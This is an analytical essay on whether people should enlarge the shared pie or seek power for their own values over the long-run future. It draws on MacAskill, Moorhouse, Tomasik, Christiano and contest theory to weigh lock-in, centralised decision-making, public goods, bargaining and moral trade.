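# Should people seek power so that their own values prevail? Cooperative and uncooperative ways to shape the long-run future

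## Two strategies for shaping the long-run future, and the case for seeking power

People who want the long-run future to go well, meaning the centuries and millennia after everyone now alive has died, can work towards aims that almost everyone shares, or they can try to secure more control for their own values. For example, a donor with ten million dollars could pay for pandemic prevention, such as surveillance for new viruses and faster vaccine production. Or she could help political allies win office, where they would write their shared view of a good society into law. Hardly anyone wants a pandemic, so money spent on prevention serves her opponents about as well as it serves her. Money spent on allies works against her opponents, who lose any seat the allies win.

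Pandemic prevention is a case of *enlarging the pie*: using resources to improve the future according to most value systems, meaning people's or groups' views of which outcomes are better than others. The pie is an amount of value, not of money or land, so groups with different values will measure it differently. Backing allies is a case of *taking a larger slice*: using resources to increase the share of the future governed by one's own values, at the expense of others' share. The donor is buying her allies *power*, the ability to bring about what one wants, even against the wishes of others. A *cooperative strategy* is a way of pursuing one's aims that other affected groups would accept, or that leaves them no worse off by their own standards. Enlarging the pie usually meets that test, while taking a larger slice usually fails it, although people who lose a fair argument or a fair election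 may accept the result.

Scott Alexander drew nearly the same distinction in *Beware Systemic Change*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, using the plot types taught in first-year English courses. Healing the sick is "man versus nature", and a campaign over the minimum wage is "man versus man". He points out that the minimum wage stays where it is because many people oppose a rise and are so far winning, or at least holding their own, not because nobody has raised the money to pass a law. A donor who joins such a fight has to account for what the other side will spend in response.

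### From moral advocacy to "responsible actors"

An early version of the debate concerned moral advocacy, the attempt to change a society's values in the hope that the change will last. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, had argued for it in an essay on *values spreading*. Christiano (2013), in *Against moral advocacy*, replied that steering the far future by making people care more about, for example, animals, God or their ancestors was a far-fetched goal. More importantly, he thought it not particularly desirable even if it could be achieved. *Considerations for growing the pie*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his core argument that people with different values can each use resources to grow the total pie or to increase their own share. He argued that all of them would much prefer a world in which the resources went into growing the pie.

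Tomasik came to agree with much of this. In a note he later attached to *values spreading*, he disowned the essay insofar as it encouraged defection in prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. He still supported using arguments and thought experiments to help people discover what they really care about, which he thought they should welcome. But he now thought that purely self-promotional spreading of values wastes resources that could go to mutually beneficial projects.

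William MacAskill, a moral philosopher at Oxford and a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, returned to the distinction in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), published by Forethought. He discusses a hypothetical "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up research so much that decades of technical progress fit into a few years. How well that period goes may depend on who makes the key decisions, chiefly in governments and the leading AI companies, so MacAskill considers a strategy he calls empowering responsible actors. He wants the people in charge to be cooperative, humble, morally serious, competent and emotionally stable, and to act for the benefit of everyone. Outsiders have some say in who those people are, since engineers choose their employers, investors choose companies, journalists expose bad behaviour, and citizens vote.

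He then gives four reasons to be wary of his own proposal, especially when someone concludes that the most responsible actor is themselves. First, people who pursue what others also want will succeed more often than people who pursue what others oppose. Second, someone behind a veil of ignorance, who didn't know which values would turn out to be theirs, would choose to enlarge the pie, and people should often act as if they were behind that veil. Third, someone who gains power may use it less nobly than they now expect, and may be wrong about who the responsible actors are. Fourth, the stakes are highest in worlds where people have a good chance of reaching accurate moral views and acting on them, and in those worlds, making one's present values prevail is less likely to be the right aim.

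MacAskill does not think these arguments are conclusive. Abolitionists, suffragists and civil rights campaigners spent decades building influence, and he thinks that gaining influence is sometimes the right thing to do. Other things equal, though, the Forethought essay favours empowering other people over empowering oneself. It also favours building systems that distribute power, and gaining influence by methods that work better for people who are right, such as public argument.

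The LessWrong post grew out of a choice much like the donor's. Its author and some friends were comparing projects that grow the pie with one that would increase their friends' share, and at first they mostly missed the general considerations against increasing that share. *Considerations for growing the pie* credits MacAskill for most of its points, but adds to his four the possibility that other people's considered values matter in themselves. If so, someone who would still disagree with others after long reflection might have reason to give weight to what those others want. The post also allows that it may be right to devote some resources to claiming one's own share.

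### A narrow target

The case for seeking power despite these reasons begins with the claim that very good futures are rare. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) defended this claim in *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the futures in which humanity survives. They measure value using gambles. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of near-term extinction is better than the second for certain. Their benchmark is the best feasible future, which they place at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A mostly-great future has at least half that value, and a near-best future, or *eutopia*, has at least nine-tenths.

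They compare this benchmark with a future that most people would call wonderful. A hundred billion people live happily and do almost anything they like so long as they harm nobody. War is over, science advances, and the natural world has recovered. Such a future could still miss most of the value that was possible. If the value of a population is the sum of its wellbeing, a galaxy of flourishing people could be billions of times more valuable than a civilisation that stays in the solar system, even if nobody in the smaller civilisation felt that anything was missing. How much value is lost also depends on what wellbeing is. If only pleasant experience counts, rich lives of friendship and striving waste resources that could have sustained far more bliss. But a universe full of blissful machines lacks nearly everything of value if friendship, knowledge and achievement count in themselves and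 the machines have none of them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *fussy* if, on that view, only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy. The clearest example is linear values, on which twice the resources are always worth twice as much. On these values, a mostly-great future has to use almost all the resources there are for some very specific purpose.

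This matters for power because different value systems have different narrow targets. Someone who wants the largest sum of pleasure and someone who wants a great variety of accomplished lives can both be fussy, and each may see almost no value in the other's ideal future. Neither is likely to get what they want unless someone deliberately aims for it.

MacAskill's illustrative figures for the whole series show how much the quality of the future could matter. Suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century, and that the future, if humanity survives, will be a tenth as good as the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would then add 2% of the best feasible value, because it would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points and the surviving future would have a tenth of full value. Making the surviving future as good as it could be would add 72%, which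 is 36 times more. So a political project with a one-in-36 chance of bringing about the best feasible future, given survival, would be worth as much as removing the entire risk to survival, which the donor's pandemic money could reduce only slightly.

The comparison is even starker for a donor whose values are both fussy and linear. Suppose that resources in other people's hands produce almost nothing she cares about, so that the future is worth roughly what her own group's share of it is worth. If that share is on course to reach 1%, raising it to 1.25% multiplies the expected value of the future by 1.25. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 100% does the same, so she would value an extra quarter of a percentage point of control as much as the end of all extinction risk.

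She could accept that arithmetic and still not seek power if other people were likely to reach her target without her. The Forethought essay lists three ways this might happen. Most people might converge, meaning that they reach the same correct views after reflection and are motivated to act on them. Some people might converge and get most of the remaining value through trade and compromise. Or near-best futures might be easy to reach, so that nobody needs to aim for them. Fussy values rule out the third possibility, so someone who holds them and expects neither convergence nor successful trade can reach her target only through control.

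Tyler John, an AI researcher and philanthropic adviser with a doctorate in philosophy, comes close to holding this position in full. Posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as tylermjohn, he put the chance that people converge on what he thinks is right at about 2.4 in a million. Almost all of that comes from the possibility that there is some kind of moral or religious truth he does not understand, which people would find in time and care about. He put the chance that others would simply come to share his exact tastes at one in a hundred million. He called these off-the-cuff guesses, and also gave a more hopeful one, that people who end up with values like his would control about one six-hundredth of all resources.

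MacAskill asked John to imagine that MacAskill was Galactic Emperor and about to turn everything into whatever he thought best. Would John really prefer a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of a universe optimised by John? John replied that he liked MacAskill's values quite a bit, but thought he might have to value his own judgement "nonillions" of times as much (a nonillion is 10^30), simply because they differ over how much scale matters. Few people would agree, but his answer is hard to fault given his premises. It shows that a strictly fussy person can take little comfort from a future run by decent people who disagree with them.

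Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that people with the correct moral view could also prevail by force, but set this possibility aside because they see no reason why such people would be more likely to win a fight. This is fair as an impartial forecast. It is less persuasive to a partisan, who needs only to believe that her own money would improve her side's odds.

Linear values are the easiest part of the argument to resist, and MacAskill himself is uneasy about them. *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) was a written debate on whether to reduce the risk of extinction or to raise the value of the futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill noted there that civilisation could affect roughly 10^22 stars. On linear values, an ideal society confined to the solar system would then capture less than one part in 10^22 of the possible value.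 A gamble with a one-in-10^22 chance of ideal societies around all those stars, and extinction otherwise, would be better than the solar-system society for certain. He called this the most problematic issue for classical utilitarianism, but added that views on which extra resources matter less and less also have serious problems. If value does have a ceiling, and a solar system of flourishing people comes close to it, the donor has little reason to want control of the stars. Her pessimism about other people can also be disputed. Reflection may bring their values closer to hers than she expects, and a group with few resources may still get much of what it wants by trading with groups that want something else.

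### Influence over a lock-in

Political victories are usually temporary. Opponents win the next election, legislatures repeal laws, and grandchildren reject their grandparents' causes. If the donor's allies hold office for eight years and their successors then undo their work, her money will have shaped policy for those eight years but not the long-run future.

Andreas Mogensen, another Oxford philosopher, raised this worry in Tremlett's symposium. He observed that extinction is permanent, whereas efforts to change values and institutions are much more vulnerable to "wash-out". He allowed one key exception, *lock-in*, in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become very hard to change for a very long time. MacAskill replied that he thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction, and described two ways it could happen. Artificial general intelligence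 could enforce institutions, and might also make rulers immortal. Star systems may also be far easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever settles them first could keep them. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he said he had not thought about it much. Neither offered a calculation, so the exchange supports taking lock-in seriously but not any particular probability.

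Toby Ord notes in *shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that if humanity's values may lock in at some stage, improving them beforehand may mean that better values guide humanity for millions of years. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi extend this idea to distributions of power, and think that moments of lock-in may well arrive within the lifetimes of people now alive. John (tylermjohn) imagines that people build powerful AI agents whose goals are well understood and do not change in unforeseen ways. Such agents would be effectively immortal and would have no natural competitors, so he reasons that whoever sets their goals can predictably determine what happens in all the space they can reach. His argument depends on the assumption that people can build agents whose goals are that well understood and stable.

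Influence may also last without a strict lock-in. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes effects that might easily not have happened, that are expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that change how good one expects the distant future to be. This can happen without anyone being trapped, since people with power may keep shaping society in the same way. In the symposium, MacAskill compared the usual mechanism to billiards, because a decision now, such as one about the rights of digital minds, could affect a later event that settles the matter permanently.

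For the advocate of power, restraint is riskier shortly before a lock-in, because a group that stands back may be leaving the entire future to people with fewer scruples, whereas in ordinary politics it can return at the next election. One answer is to delay or soften the lock-in, which people with many different values could support because any of them might otherwise lose. In the essay on responsible actors, MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless legislators reauthorise them after a set period, such as 20 years. But such a delay needs wide agreement, and the donor may doubt that she will get it.

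### One decision-maker against many

The remaining argument for concentrating power comes from MacAskill's own passage, and it works even for someone with no special confidence in their own values. It depends on a simple model from the essay with Moorhouse, in which the value of the future is a product:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x_N

Each x is a score between 0 and 1 for how well people handle one challenge, such as the treatment of digital minds or the division of resources in space. Because the scores are multiplied, a single very low score makes the result very low. Six scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a person who has severe depression but whose life goes well in every other respect, and whose wellbeing may be closer to that of an average life than to that of the best lives.

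Suppose there are five challenges, and the score on each is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average score is 0.5, and the expected value of the future is 0.5^5, or 1/32, about 3% of the maximum. Anything that improves all the scores at once is especially useful. Raising one average from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the expected value from 0.031 to 0.0375, while raising all five lifts it to 0.078. Putting better people in charge might raise all five, which is why MacAskill finds the strategy attractive.

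Correlation has a larger effect. A footnote to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* considers what happens if the five scores are always equal, so that a society that handles one challenge well handles the others equally well. The value of the future is then U^5, where U is the shared random score, and the expected value of U^5 is 1/6, about 17%. That is more than five times as high as before, although the average score on each challenge is still 0.5. A single decision-maker who settles everything might produce such a correlation. MacAskill concludes that one decision-maker could be better than many, even if that person would do somewhat worse on each challenge.

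In a simple version of the argument, people get each of the five challenges either right or wrong, and the future has value only if they get all five right. If many separate decision-makers have a 50% chance of getting each challenge right, independent of the other challenges, their chance of getting all five right is 0.5^5, or about 3%. A single decision-maker, by contrast, has a 40% chance of getting all five right and otherwise gets all five wrong. This person is less likely than the many to get any given challenge right, but about thirteen times as likely to produce a valuable future.

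Most of that gap comes from correlation and not from the number of people in charge, as swapping the assumptions shows:

| Who decides | Chance of getting each challenge right | Successes independent | All right or all wrong together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many decision-makers | 0.5 | 3.1% | 50% |
| One decision-maker | 0.4 | 1.0% | 40% |

Within each column the many do better. The single decision-maker does better only in the diagonal comparison, where one person's judgements are correlated and those of the many are not. A little correlation is enough to produce this result. If there is a 6% chance that the one person's judgements are all right or all wrong together, and they are otherwise independent, the chance of success is about 3.4%, slightly better than the 3.1% for the many. There is some reason to expect such a correlation, since a thoughtful person who takes good advice will probably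 do so on every subject, and a fanatic will probably be fanatical on every subject. But many decision-makers can also have correlated judgements if they share good information, good advisers and good procedures for deliberation, and if that can be arranged, there is no need to put one person in charge.

The result also depends on how much value each failure removes. If value were the sum of the five scores rather than their product, the many would achieve 50% of the possible value on average and the single decision-maker 40%. In an intermediate case, where each failure halves the value of the future, the single decision-maker still does much better, by 42% to 24%. The many do better once each failure removes less than about a fifth of the remaining value. So the argument suits people who believe that one mistake can ruin everything, and they are largely the same people who find the narrow-target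 argument convincing.

The model rests on two further assumptions. The first is a floor at zero, so the worst a bad ruler can do is waste the future. If a ruler who gets everything wrong instead creates suffering on a vast scale, and that is as bad as full success is good, then a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of disaster have a negative expected value. The second is the figure of 0.4, which is stipulated and describes a well-chosen decision-maker, who may not be the kind of person who wins a struggle for control. MacAskill notes that the argument runs against his general preference for decentralised power. He finds it intriguing, but given the "terrible track record" of centralised power, he wants people to handle the argument with care and investigate it further before acting on it.

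### "Longterm power grabs"

If control matters this much, one might suspect that most efforts to improve the long-run future are bids for control described in kinder terms. John voiced this suspicion in Tremlett's symposium, in a comment of 19 March 2025 about trajectory changes, which improve the long-term future by some means other than preventing an existential catastrophe. He described them as "just longterm power grabs by people with a certain set of values", a view he called cynical and oversimplified, but also roughly his own.

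The description fits the donor's political allies well, but it fits a rule that laws must lapse after 20 years less well, because such a rule limits everyone's influence over the future, including its proposers'. *Considerations for growing the pie* likewise counts work to prevent a takeover by a small group of humans, and work to promote good reflection, as enlarging the pie. John could reply that the values he had in mind could be "moral, epistemic, or otherwise". A taste for reflection is an epistemic value, and people who would rather fix a revealed doctrine in place forever do lose something when reflection prevails. But if that loss is enough to make promoting reflection a power grab, then preventing pandemics is one too, because the few people who think the world would be better without humans lose by it. It is more useful to ask how many value systems lose by a given change, and how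 much.

John also observed that powerful people compete fiercely over resources today, but very few of them try to control the distant future, because people discount it so steeply. He concluded that trajectory changes should meet the least resistance when they leave present power alone and reallocate it only later. On this reasoning, a larger share of the far future is valuable and takes few resources to secure. That will remain true only while few others want it. The donor's opponents can make the same calculation with their own values in place of hers, and once they act on it, each side will spend resources cancelling the other's gains.

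## Conflict, trade and compromise between groups with different values

A simple game shows what happens when both sides act on the case for control. Two groups share a pie of 100, with 50 each. Each group can use its resources either to enlarge the pie by 20, which the groups split equally, or to shift 15 from the other group to itself. What each gets depends on both choices:

| | Group B enlarges | Group B takes |
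|---|---|---|
| Group A enlarges | 70 each | A gets 45, B gets 75 |
| Group A takes | A gets 75, B gets 45 | 50 each |

If both enlarge the pie, it grows to 140. If both take, it stays at 100 and the two transfers cancel. If only one takes, the pie grows to 120, and the taker gets half of that plus 15, or 75.

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Group A gets 75 by taking rather than 70 by enlarging if B enlarges, and 50 rather than 45 if B takes, so A does better by taking in either case. The same is true of B. But if both take, they get 50 each, when they could have had 70 each by enlarging. A group that switches from enlarging to taking gains only 5, because it takes 15 from the other group but gives up 10, its half of the growth it would have produced. The other group loses 25.

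Taking is tempting only when a group can take more from the others than it would receive from the growth it creates. If each of two groups could enlarge the pie by 40, its own half would be 20, so even a purely self-interested group would rather enlarge the pie than take 15. The temptation grows with the number of groups. With ten equal groups, each receives only 2 of the 20 it creates, so it would rather take 15 from the others, although each would gain 20 if they all enlarged the pie. A donor with fussy values may think that ordinary improvements add very little to the pie as she measures it. She therefore loses less from mutual taking, but she still gains nothing from a transfer that her opponents cancel.

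### What rivals spend on winning

The game treats taking as free, apart from the growth that the taker gives up. Real struggles for control use up money, talent and time. Economists study them as *contests*, in which rivals spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, surveys the standard model, and one of his examples is two political parties that advertise to win office. Each party's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If party 1 spends G₁, party 2 spends G₂, and office is worth V to each of them, party 1 can expect

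V × G₁ / (G₁ + G₂) − G₁

Party 1 should keep spending until another dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar, which happens when V × G₂ / (G₁ + G₂)² = 1. Two equally placed rivals spend the same amount, G, so the condition becomes V / (4G) = 1. Each therefore spends V/4, and their combined spending equals half the value of the prize.

For example, if office is worth $100 million to each party, each spends $25 million on advertising for an even chance of winning, and its expected gain is $25 million. If neither advertised, they would still have an even chance, and each party's expected gain would be $50 million. But neither can safely stop alone, because a party that spends nothing is certain to lose to a rival that spends $25 million. If both stopped, either could win office by spending a few dollars.

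The fraction of one half comes from this particular formula. In Corchón's more general version, n equal rivals together spend (n − 1)/n of the prize, so ten rivals use up 90%. If money is less effective, so that each side's chances depend on the square root of its spending, two rivals use up only a quarter. In other models, the odds depend on the absolute gap between the two budgets. Neither party would then spend anything on a $100 million prize if each extra million raised its odds by less than one percentage point, whatever the rival spent. So the waste depends on how easily money buys influence, and nobody knows how easily it buys influence over the values that will guide the distant future.

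Some contests also produce something useful. Corchón observes that a planner who cared about social welfare would stop a fight over monopoly rights but might subsidise a race to invent something. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) applies his distinction between open argument and self-promotion to lobbying. Opposing groups that improve the debate may do some good even if opinion stays as divided as before, but two groups that rely on smears and manipulative images would each gain if both cut back.

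Tomasik quotes a 2008 proposal by Toby Ord in which charities for and against gun control would each redirect some of their funds to a cause they both support, such as aid to poor countries. The balance between them would stay the same, so the aid would be a pure gain. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that does this. He suspects that each side overrates its own effectiveness, and that the less effective side does not want to admit that it is less effective by giving up more money than the other.

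Equal cuts in spending would favor the stronger side, because only the ratio of spending matters in the contest formula. A side with $30 million has a 75% chance of winning against a side with $10 million. If each cuts $5 million, the budgets become $25 million and $5 million, and the stronger side's chance rises to 83%. To keep the odds the same, the stronger side would have to give up three dollars for every dollar its rival gives up, and it might well object to that.

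### Goods that altruists underfund

Altruists can waste resources in much the same way even when they don't oppose each other. Suppose that one donor cares most about art, another cares most about wilderness, and both also care about preventing pandemics. Each has $10 million. By each donor's own standards, a million dollars does 3 units of good if spent on her favourite cause, 2 if spent on preventing pandemics, and none if spent on the other donor's favourite.

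If each donor funds her favourite, each gets 30 units. If both fund prevention, each gets 40, because each values all $20 million of prevention. But if one funds her favourite while the other funds prevention, the first gets 50 and the second gets 20. This is another prisoner's dilemma, even though neither donor is selfish or wishes the other harm. Each is tempted to *free-ride*, which means enjoying a good that someone else has paid for.

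Donors who look for neglected causes can easily fall into this pattern. A cause that many people value already attracts money, so an extra dollar often seems to do more good elsewhere. Each donor may be right about her own dollar, yet they would all be better off if everyone gave more to the causes they share.

How much they could gain depends on how far their priorities differ. If returns are constant, a group gains by moving all its money to the shared cause only when the number of donors is larger than the ratio of the value each places on her favourite cause to the value she places on the shared one. In the example that ratio is 1.5, so two donors are enough. If each thought her favourite ten times as valuable as prevention, two donors would do better to fund their own favourites, but eleven would gain by all funding prevention. Differences this wide also make it tempting to spend money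 on converting other donors. Those donors would be worse off, at least by their present standards, and might pay for campaigns to win their supporters back.

Even altruists who agree completely about what is good can fail to achieve it. In *Doing Our “Best”?*, Hayward imagines Henry, a graduate who wants to make the world better and asks an organisation called Doing the Best We Can for advice. It agrees that political reform would do more good than charity, but only if a great many people work for it. It thinks this is unlikely, so it advises Henry to take a well-paid job and give his money away. Henry's equally able and committed friends get the same advice, and by following it they help make reform as unlikely as the organisation predicted. Hayward calls this the altruist's dilemma.

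Hayward compares this problem to a game in which two people achieve 20 units of good if both choose one option, 10 if both choose the other, and nothing if they choose differently. Despite the problem's name, it is not a prisoner's dilemma, because neither person would abandon the better option if they were sure that the other had chosen it. However, each is waiting for a reason to expect this. If each treats the other's choice as a coin toss, the better option has an expected value of 10 and the worse one 5, so both will choose the better one. But suppose that reform needs 80 campaigners out of 100 people. If everyone treats each other person's choice as a coin toss, they will see almost no chance of reaching 80, and they will all give to charity instead.

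Hayward considers a different way of reasoning, in which each person asks what the group should do and then plays their part in it. But he concedes that this is best only if enough others reason the same way. In practice, altruists can talk to each other, and if they share an aim, a simple promise may be enough. Once Henry expects his friends to campaign, for example, he wants to campaign too. A promise is not enough for the donors who prefer art and wilderness, because even after each has promised to fund prevention, each would still rather spend the money on her favourite. People with different aims therefore also need some way to hold each other to the agreement, or some reason to keep it without being held to it.

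### Moral public goods

The possible gains are much larger when many people are involved. A *moral public good* is something, such as an end to extreme poverty, that many people want for moral reasons. Once it exists, everyone who wanted it has what they wanted, including those who did not contribute.

In *Moral public goods*, a LessWrong post, Paul Christiano imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares about himself as much as about all the peasants together. A dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but the noble values any one peasant's welfare at a millionth of his own. So by his own standards, a dollar given away is worth only a hundredth of a dollar kept. But if a tax takes a dollar from every noble, the peasants receive a thousand dollars, which he values at ten times the dollar he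 loses. He therefore has good reason both to refuse to give on his own and to vote for the tax.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), by MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, applies the idea to the distant future. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else cares about, or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good. Acting separately, they all build simulations. If they all agree to build the shared good instead, each gets a million galaxies of it and is a thousand times better off by their own standards.

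A second example from Forethought shows how the distribution of power matters. In it, the world has $100 trillion to spend. People want ordinary comforts, which matter less to them the more they have. They also want the shared good and simulations of themselves. They value both linearly, but a dollar spent on simulations is worth five billion times as much to them as a dollar spent on the shared good.

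| Who decides | Spent on comforts | Spent on simulations | Spent on the shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | nearly everything | $0 |
| 10 billion people, acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

If 10 billion people agree to give a dollar each to a shared good, each person's dollar secures $10 billion for it. Even someone who values a dollar of private spending five billion times as much as a dollar for the shared good would gain from this agreement. A single ruler with the same preference has nobody to bargain with and buys only simulations. This counts against the argument that one decision-maker might be better than many, because even a ruler with some concern for the common good might do nothing for it.

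The result does not hold for every kind of preference. Suppose 900 people share 1,000 units of resources, and each wants exactly one unit of private goods. If everyone values the shared good at a thousandth of private goods, a collective agreement multiplies its value by 900, which still leaves it slightly below the value of private goods. The 900 people therefore satisfy their private wants first and leave 100 units for the shared good, while a single ruler would take one unit and leave 999. Forethought also points out that people today often seem to give a fixed fraction of their resources to moral causes, however much good the money can do. If that habit lasts, people will not spend more on shared goods when an agreement makes each contribution achieve more.

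People also have to reach the agreement and keep to it, and each would prefer everyone else to pay. One device is an assurance contract, which binds those who sign only if enough others sign. If the contract needs every signature, one stubborn or mistaken person can block it. If it needs only 90%, each person may hope that the others will reach the threshold without them, since one signature among millions is very unlikely to decide the matter. People might even change their own values so that they no longer want the good the contract would fund and aren't asked to pay for it. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor therefore think that the best arrangement, for now, is widely distributed power under a government that can tax people for goods they vote for.

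Some shared goods are not worth having. Forethought mentions that people might pool their money to punish wrongdoers excessively, which would be worse than each person spending it on themselves. People might also cooperate within narrower groups. A nationalist who values a benefit to the nation a hundred times as much as the same benefit to humanity will gain more by cooperating with a billion compatriots than with 10 billion people worldwide. Such a group can solve its own free-rider problem and still compete with outsiders for a larger share.

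### Bargaining instead of fighting

Groups whose values conflict directly can still do better than fight. Tomasik imagines a race between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. Whichever side first controls artificial general intelligence can impose its values on the future. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0 and has a 50% chance of winning, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

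A compromise might give each of them about 60. The welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals do not depend on, while keeping some of every species. They could also offer lifelike robot animals that would suffer less. Because the ecologists do not value all wildlife equally, the welfarists can get much of what they want while sparing most of what the ecologists treasure.

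There are usually many compromises that both sides would prefer to a fight. The *Nash bargaining solution*, named after the mathematician John Nash, selects one of them. It measures each side's gain over what that side would get if talks failed, which here is the expected result of fighting, and chooses the agreement with the largest product of the two gains. The product is zero if either side gains nothing, so the chosen agreement benefits both. The method does not require comparing the two sides' values on a common scale, because doubling one side's numbers doubles every product and does not change which agreement has the largest.

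Tomasik illustrates this with a simple formula for the possible agreements, in which the ecologists get 100 − A²/100 if the welfarists get A. When both sides have a fallback of 50, the solution is the value of A that maximises

(A − 50) × (50 − A²/100)

This gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, the fallbacks become 20 for the welfarists and 80 for the ecologists, and the solution gives them about 33 and 89. Both sides gain in either case, but the stronger side gets much more of what it wants. Tomasik accepts this, remarking that "might makes right" in such bargains.

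So people who expect to bargain still have a strong reason to seek power beforehand. If the welfarists could raise their chance of winning from 20% to 50%, a fight would gain 30 points in value for them and the bargain about 27, so the prospect of compromise hardly weakens their motive to build up strength before talks begin. Corchón reports a related mathematical result from his work with Matthias Dahm. If rivals divide a prize in proportion to the effect of their spending, the outcome can match a Nash bargain weighted by their efforts. Rivals can avoid the waste of a contest only if they agree early or also agree to limit their preparations.

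An early agreement may not suit a group that expects to grow. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small but could become much larger, and he would not want it to settle too soon for too little. He compares the movement to a start-up deciding whether to sell. But waiting can also go wrong, as it did for Groupon, which turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and had a lower market value by 2012.

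Rivals can also fail to reach a bargain that would help them both. Tomasik cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that two states with perfect information should always prefer a settlement that roughly reflects their odds of winning over going to war. Real opponents often disagree about the odds, and each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Some people hold certain values sacred, and offering them money can make them less willing to give way, though they may agree if the other side concedes something else they hold sacred. A side may also break the bargain once it has won.

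### Certain shares and moral trade

Compromise also has the advantage of replacing a gamble with a guaranteed outcome. How much a group gains from this depends on how it values additional resources. The table compares the value of a guaranteed share of all resources with the value of a gamble whose probability of winning everything equals that share. Having everything is assigned a value of 1.

| Value of a share s | Certain 80% | 80% chance of everything | Certain 20% | 20% chance of everything |
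|---|---|---|---|---|
| s (linear) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| √s (diminishing returns) | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| s² (increasing returns) | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

A group with a square-root value function does better by taking a guaranteed share of the resources than by gambling on getting them all. The weaker side gains most, since a guaranteed fifth is worth more than twice as much to it as a one-in-five chance of everything. People who want only one immortal copy of themselves, an example from Tomasik, would gain far more, because they need only a tiny share. Groups whose values have increasing returns would rather gamble. This would be true of someone who wanted to build the largest possible happy brain, if the brain's value rose with the square of its size. Tomasik thinks such values are rare.

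The certain share and the gamble are worth the same to a group with linear values. But it may still want to avoid the losses a contest would cause, and it may want different resources than its rival does. In one of Tomasik's examples, one side needs stars for energy and the other needs planets for metal. Suppose each side gets 90% of its value from the resource it prefers and 10% from the other. An equal split of everything gives each side half of the possible value, but if one side takes all the stars and the other takes all the planets, each gets 90%.

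An exchange of this kind is a *moral trade* if each side accepts it because they think it makes the world morally better. Ord wrote a paper with that title in 2015, and MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss the idea in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. In their example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about littering. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it.

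Their cosmic example is a society in which most people would be content with an ideal version of ordinary life, while a minority of utilitarians want to fill as much of the universe as possible with wellbeing. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach. Each group would then have nearly everything it wanted, even if the utilitarians had started with very little power. Such a trade is a serious alternative to seeking control for someone in the minority, provided that she has enough influence to have something to offer and that the majority does not care much about distant galaxies.

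### Where the gains from trade run out

The bargain over the Milky Way works because the majority's wants are easy to satisfy. In the same Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much smaller gains from trade when both groups have linear values and do not discount the future, because each wants every galaxy. They can still gain if the same resources can serve both views. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might build a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

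Suppose that two groups each own one galaxy. Turning both galaxies into such a hybrid society benefits both groups only if the hybrid achieves more than half of the best possible value on each view. At 70%, the two hybrid galaxies are worth 1.4 galaxies to each group. At 40%, they are worth only 0.8, and each group does better alone. Even a perfect hybrid can only double what each group has. A hundredfold gain, as Forethought observes in its 2026 paper, would need a hybrid that came close to the best on a hundred views at once, and fussy values make this unlikely.

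Moral public goods offer a way around this limit, but only for people who value some of the same things. Even if each person values a shared good at a thousandth of their favourite, a large enough number of them can make enormous gains on linear values by contributing to it jointly. A group that sees no value in anything others want has no shared good to contribute to. The donor with strictly fussy values is close to this position, so neither argument gives her much reason to cooperate.

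She may do somewhat better by trading with people who are easy to satisfy, but that also has a limit. She will be competing for their claims to distant galaxies with everyone else who has linear values, including people who want galaxies as collector's items or as sites for shrines to themselves. Forethought roughly guesses that people with the relevant altruistic preferences are ten times as common among those with linear values as in the whole population. If they are one in a thousand of the population, trade might raise their share of the resources from 0.1% to something like 1%, which is well worth having but still leaves 99% to others.

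MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a group may find it harder to trade with people who nearly agree with it than with people whose values are very different. Suppose that Annie and Bob both think worship supremely important but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. No act of worship can serve both gods, so Annie and Bob have little to exchange, while either of them could strike a bargain with Claudia. This applies most clearly to their disagreement about which god to worship. Their similarity might still help them jointly fund something they both value, such as the freedom to worship.

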